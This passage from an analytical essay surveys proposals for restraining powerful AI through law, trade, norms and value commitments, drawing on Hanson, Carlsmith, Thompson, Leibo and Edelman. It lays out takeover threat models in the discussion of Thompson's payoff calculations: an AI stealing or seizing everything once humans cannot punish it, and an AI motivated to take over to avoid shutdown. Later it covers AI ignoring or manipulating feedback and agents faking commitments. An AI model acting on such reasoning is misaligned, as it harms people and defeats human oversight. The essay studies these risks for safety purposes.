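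The legal order also protects humans less if AIs can rob them without making one another feel unsafe. Grace feared that a sharp division between humans and robots would make this possible, because robbing humans would look like a special case that set no precedent. She hoped that a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures would blur the line. Hanson similarly recommends that humans and robots live among one another and use the same institutions to settle disputes within and between the two groups.

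### Carlsmith's assessment

Carlsmith considers Hanson's case under-argued. Hanson expects people to train AIs to fit into a human economy, and Carlsmith thinks he concludes too quickly from this that AIs will have values fairly similar to human ones. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson too readily assumes that laws against murder and theft will still restrain AIs once they hold most of the hard power. This criticism is fair to the 2009 essay, where Hanson says that good law matters most but doesn't explain why the strong would keep it. Grace's argument partly explains why they would, but only for a world in which no AI or group of AIs dominates.

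A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson on this point, arguing that clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't, because they have different interests and don't think of themselves as one group. AIs might also be on different sides in most conflicts. Another commenter replied that the result for humans might be much the same even if AIs didn't unite. The reply seems right if rival AIs fight over human property, but wrong if their rivalry makes each of them want a law that protects everyone. Neither commenter showed which is more likely.

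Hanson also accuses people who worry about AI of treating it as an alien "other". He argues that human values will keep changing too, so distant descendants might seem as strange to people today as any AI. Carlsmith accepts that this is uncomfortable, but replies that it's reasonable to fear someone when the difference is that they are willing to kill. He adds that if future humans would create a worthless world, that would be a reason to influence human values as well, not to stop worrying about AI.

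### A model of trade and theft

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) goes further than Hanson in describing how a powerful AI might behave if it cared nothing for people. Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals, humans can either do nothing or pay to take the zinc back and punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity.

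Suppose the AI gets 10 from a successful theft, 6 from trade and −5 from being punished, while humans lose 8 from a theft and 3 from punishing it. Humans will punish a theft because 3 is less than 8. The AI can predict this, so it compares 6 with −5 and buys the zinc. If the AI becomes strong enough that humans would lose 9 from punishing a theft, they won't punish it. The AI then compares 6 with 10 and steals.

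Thompson next removes the threat of punishment and looks for other restraints:

- If several AIs compete for what humans produce and humans can move, an AI that takes too much will drive them to its rivals.
- If one AI rules everyone but is patient, it takes only part of what humans produce, so that they keep producing more.
- If the AI has no long-term stake in humanity, people can produce only what they need to live. It can't steal goods that don't exist yet, so it has to pay for them in advance. This part of the argument draws on a model of banditry in precolonial Africa.

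Humans do worse in each case than in the one before. But Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares only about the near future.

These restraints depend on the AI wanting what humans produce. Suppose humans have a stock of goods worth 50, and a ruling AI can take 4 a year without discouraging them from producing. Taking everything brings 50 once, while ruling brings 4/(1 − d), where d is the AI's discount factor. Ruling is at least as good when d is 0.92 or more. But if the AI could remove the humans and make 6 a year from their land itself, seizing everything would bring more both now and in every later year, so the AI's patience would not protect humans.

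Refusing to produce is also a weak defence against an AI that can force people to work, as Big forced Little to grow his garden. Thompson's argument is therefore most convincing when the AI is strong but not self-sufficient, which may be the case for a period before the retirement Hanson has in mind.

### Law made for AI, and by AI

Some recent writers propose giving AI rights so that it has a stake in the law. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes making an AI a legal person that owns the computers it runs on and its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. It argues that a superintelligent AI's main reason for taking over would be that humans can turn it off, so if the law removed that threat and there were many AIs, none would need to seek total control.

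This would make the legal order more valuable to the AI, as Grace's argument requires, and so make the AI more willing to keep the law. But the proposal would also make these rights inalienable, so humans could presumably no longer use some of the punishments in Thompson's model, such as cutting off an AI's computing power, against an AI that broke the law.

Others want developers to build respect for law into AI. In *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, Boeglin (2026) proposes a "law-first approach" to alignment. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt and Caputo (2026) suggest using legal concepts as a model for making AI systems reliable and able to cooperate. They list practical problems, including how to decide which laws a system should follow and how to test whether it follows them in real conditions. These proposals could work where Hanson's doesn't, because a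 system that obeys the law for its own sake will obey it even when nobody can punish it. But obeying the law for its own sake is a value, so people would again have to find out whether the AI really has it.

AI may also come to write and enforce the laws people hope will restrain it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that AI agents might use legal reasoning that nobody else can follow, or make rules that are neither public nor general. Perfect enforcement could make laws harder to reform, and whoever controls the enforcing agents would have unprecedented power. Grace counts a law permitting theft from a minority as a breach of the legal order she describes, but humans might not notice the breach if they couldn't understand the law.

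### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

Hanson asks people to care less about an AI's values, while Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is one set of human values to give it. In *Societal and technological progress*, they argue that much alignment research assumes that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would come to agree on a single ethics. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and find it in Yudkowsky's 2004 idea of "coherent extrapolated volition", which would have AI do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

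Leibo and colleagues compare the axiom to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace with another to get a different geometry that is just as consistent. They think researchers can similarly study AI safety without assuming that people will ever agree, but they don't claim to have proved that assumption false.

They argue in part that many disagreements continue even when people have more education, information and time to think. Some cultures think fairness means equal shares, while others give more to those who need more, work harder or have higher rank. This evidence can't refute a claim about ideal conditions, since nobody has observed them. But it suggests that AI developers shouldn't wait for agreement, because people will use AI systems under ordinary conditions.

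They also argue that a community may punish people for breaking a useless rule just as it does for breaking one it needs, so people who learn its rules can't easily tell the two kinds apart. People have the same difficulty telling which of their moral principles other cultures would accept. Researchers who try to write down universal values will therefore probably include some local ones without noticing.

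### Norms, sanctions and divided power

In place of agreement on values, Leibo and colleagues recommend what they call the appropriateness framework. They think people with different beliefs live together by following norms and using institutions such as courts and legislatures to manage their disputes. AI should learn to behave appropriately in each setting. An offensive joke might be acceptable from an AI that helps comedians, for example, but not from one that provides technical support. They propose four design principles:

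| Principle | What it means |
|---|---|
| Contextual grounding | The AI gets information about where it is, whom it serves and what is happening |
| Community customization | Communities adapt the AI's norms to their own values, within limits set by the wider society |
| Continual adaptation | The AI keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release |
| Polycentric governance | Users, developers, platforms and regulators each have authority over part of its behaviour |

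Some of these principles have obvious drawbacks. An AI that takes context into account needs a lot of information about the people around it, so Leibo and colleagues also call for strong privacy protections.

They think people also follow norms for reasons other than agreement. Someone may accept a judge's ruling because the procedure was fair, or obey a law out of fear, self-interest or habit. Even if people widely shared a goal such as preventing human extinction, they would still need institutions, because they would disagree about how much to sacrifice for it and many would be tempted to leave the work to others, as in the public goods game.

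Leibo and colleagues expect powerful AI systems to seek more power, but they don't want to rely on removing this drive from each system. They think the greatest danger is that a single agent or close coalition, whether human, AI or mixed, will gain overwhelming power. So they recommend dividing authority among many institutions that can monitor and punish misconduct. Grace's argument for law requires the same division of power. Both proposals can therefore do without shared values only as long as agents prevent one another from becoming dominant.

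The main difference from Hanson is that Leibo and colleagues don't take values as given. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo et al., 2026) describes people as completing patterns they have learned, much as a language model does. A person asks what someone like her does in a situation like this one, and the answer comes from her society. This meets Hayward's objection to treating other people's conduct as fixed, because norms can change what people want as well as what they do.

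### Objections to the appropriateness framework

After Leibo and his co-authors posted a version of their paper on an AI safety forum, several readers said the group had misunderstood alignment research. One wrote that rational agents can have any values, and that coherent extrapolated volition means acting where human values already agree, not forcing them to agree. Another cited Yudkowsky's statement that he would be satisfied with any method that gave humanity a good chance of having survivors. This reader thought most researchers are trying to make AI care about human goals, not to discover an objective morality.

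Leibo replied that many people accept this distinction but still make assumptions that blur it. In practice, somebody has to decide where human values agree, and that person belongs to a particular culture. To people from another culture, the result may look just like an attempt to impose agreement. He also rejected the idea that agents start with fixed values. In his example, someone who grows up with rock music and goes to concerts with friends comes to see herself as someone who likes rock, and then chooses more of it.

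His first reply is a good objection to any detailed list of human values, but a weak one to Yudkowsky's minimal aim, since people in almost every culture would prefer not to die in an AI takeover. An AI that valued human survival wouldn't have to take sides on religion, fairness or music.

Readers also questioned how far norms shape preferences. One pointed out that biology matters too, giving the example of people made more irritable by exposure to alcohol before birth. Leibo answered that every theory leaves something out and that the test of a theory is whether it is useful. Another reader noted that hunters may watch animals follow group norms without ever adopting those norms themselves, because human biology gives them no tendency to. This example is more worrying for the framework, because an AI could likewise learn human norms perfectly without coming to care about them.

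A different complaint, about atrocities, came from a reader who liked the idea of many communities living by their own norms but thought some practices were simply wrong. This reader would rather oppose a community that considered such practices essential than compromise with it. Leibo and colleagues deny that "anything goes". They say peaceful coexistence often depends on widely held rules, such as the condemnation of war crimes, but they regard these rules as human inventions that people defend for practical reasons rather than as timeless truths.

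That answer works for practices that most communities already condemn. It is less helpful to an abolitionist in a society that accepts slavery, who can't appeal to a widely held norm and may see no room for trade. Force may then be necessary, as in one of the paper's examples. After the US Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools in 1954, the federal government forced unwilling communities to comply. Leibo and colleagues use the case to show that people can live under rules they dislike. But the government also overruled those communities' norms, and to judge when that is right, people need some standard besides the norms being overruled.

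The last major objection was that sanctions will stop working. One reader expected AI to think faster and better than any human before 2028, and AI's total thinking power to far exceed humanity's before 2035. The reader thought people would not stay in control for long after that, so they would need an AI they could trust with their lives. Advice on polite chatbots seemed to overlook this problem.

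Leibo answered that his theory was never mainly about politeness. Awkward behaviour is just the most common way AI acts inappropriately today, and the possible harm will grow as people let AI make more important decisions. He thought lessons from governing chatbots would apply to these systems too. The reader had also quoted a prediction from a longer paper by Leibo and others that humans and AI would most likely share institutions that grew out of present ones. Leibo conceded that this didn't really follow from the theory.

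The 2025 paper also considers an AI that is powerful enough to manipulate or ignore the feedback it gets. It proposes decentralised feedback mechanisms that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. This is a sensible aim, but the paper doesn't explain how to build such mechanisms, and they would be of little use once an AI could safely ignore them all.

Another reader suggested that humans would be most likely to survive if AI followed human norms even when nobody could punish it, but added that this isn't very different from giving it a minimum of human values. Once sanctions fail, a system that keeps norms for their own sake would be hard to tell apart from one with a few humane values. Similarly, in the truce between religions, a side that valued toleration for its own sake could keep the peace even after becoming strong enough to win.

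*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) supports Leibo and colleagues on a narrower point. It presents alignment as a problem of governance as well as engineering, because the results depend on what goals people give a system, who has which information, and whose interests count. Any community that customises an AI has to decide whose interests count among its own members. A majority could easily choose norms that treat a minority badly and then use the AI to help enforce them.

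### Commitments based on values

Leibo and colleagues want AI to follow norms without assuming that anyone shares the values behind them. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, think AI agents also need some understanding of those values to cooperate with one another. They worry agents that only try to satisfy individual preferences could escalate a minor trade dispute into threats of sanctions and cyberattacks.

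Edelman and colleagues object to preferences because a ranking of outcomes leaves out the reasons behind it. A person who scrolls through social media all evening may be enjoying her friends' company or may be addicted, and her behaviour can look the same either way. On The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*), Joe Edelman contrasts preferences, such as a taste for short or flowery writing, with norms and values, and he considers differences in norms and values more important. An agent that treats a moral objection as a taste may offer money to someone who wants to hear reasons.

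They think writing values down as plain text doesn't solve the problem, because a phrase such as "be helpful" can mean many things. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, one helpful system might provide them and another might refuse. They recommend "thick models of value", which record what a value is for, how it relates to other values and when it applies, without saying which values people should hold.

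For negotiations, they propose that AI agents make value-based commitments to each other. Programs can already cooperate by reading each other's code, but a language model can't easily prove what another model will do. An agent could instead state which outcomes it cares about and which norms it will follow. Agents could also look for agreements they can justify to each other and to the institutions that enforce those agreements, instead of considering only what each side gains.

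Suppose one AI agent buys medicine for a hospital and another sells it for a manufacturer. They can agree on a price and a delivery date, but they can't write a clause for every emergency. If the seller commits to not exploiting patients' danger for profit, the buyer can reasonably predict what the seller will do in an epidemic that neither foresaw. The buyer only needs to understand and believe the commitment, even if it doesn't share the value behind it.

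*Full-Stack Alignment* is less opposed to the conditional view than it first appears, because it argues that agents need shared *understandings* of values and norms, which is a weaker requirement than ranking all outcomes by the same standard. But understandings can differ too. The seller may think that doubling its price in an epidemic only reflects higher costs, while the buyer calls this exploitation. Similarly, the students in Leipzig who shared a norm of fairness disagreed about how far an offer could fall below the fair share.

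Edelman and colleagues present this as a research programme and don't report a test of such negotiations. Their most relevant evidence comes from an earlier experiment by Klingefjord and others on how ChatGPT should answer difficult questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model interviewed a representative sample of Americans about what they would consider when choosing an answer. People who began with a religious instruction often turned out to care about things like whether the girl could talk to someone with more life experience. Participants then judged which values were wiser in which situations, and the researchers combined their judgements. Afterwards, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

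This is encouraging evidence that people can accept a way to settle disputes while still disagreeing on values. But the participants were choosing how a chatbot should talk to a stranger, and they lost nothing if their view was rejected. Two companies' agents dividing a market would have much more reason to reject a process that decided against them.

They would also have a reason to lie. Suppose a deal with an honest partner is worth 6 to an agent, a deal with a cheat costs it 4, and refusing is worth 0. If a fraction h of those who claim a principled commitment mean it, the agent should accept only if

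6h − 4(1 − h) > 0

and so only if h is above 0.4. Anyone can copy the wording of a sincere commitment, so if claims alone win deals, cheats have every reason to make them, and h may fall below this level. Edelman and colleagues list false claims of commitment among the problems they haven't solved. They suggest looking for ways to assess a negotiator's integrity.

A record of kept promises would help in ordinary business, where cheaters risk losing future deals. It would be weaker evidence about an AI that was gaining power, because a selfish AI would also keep its promises while others could punish it. To learn whether the AI would still keep its promises once no one could punish it, people would have to examine its values directly or give it the power and see what it did.
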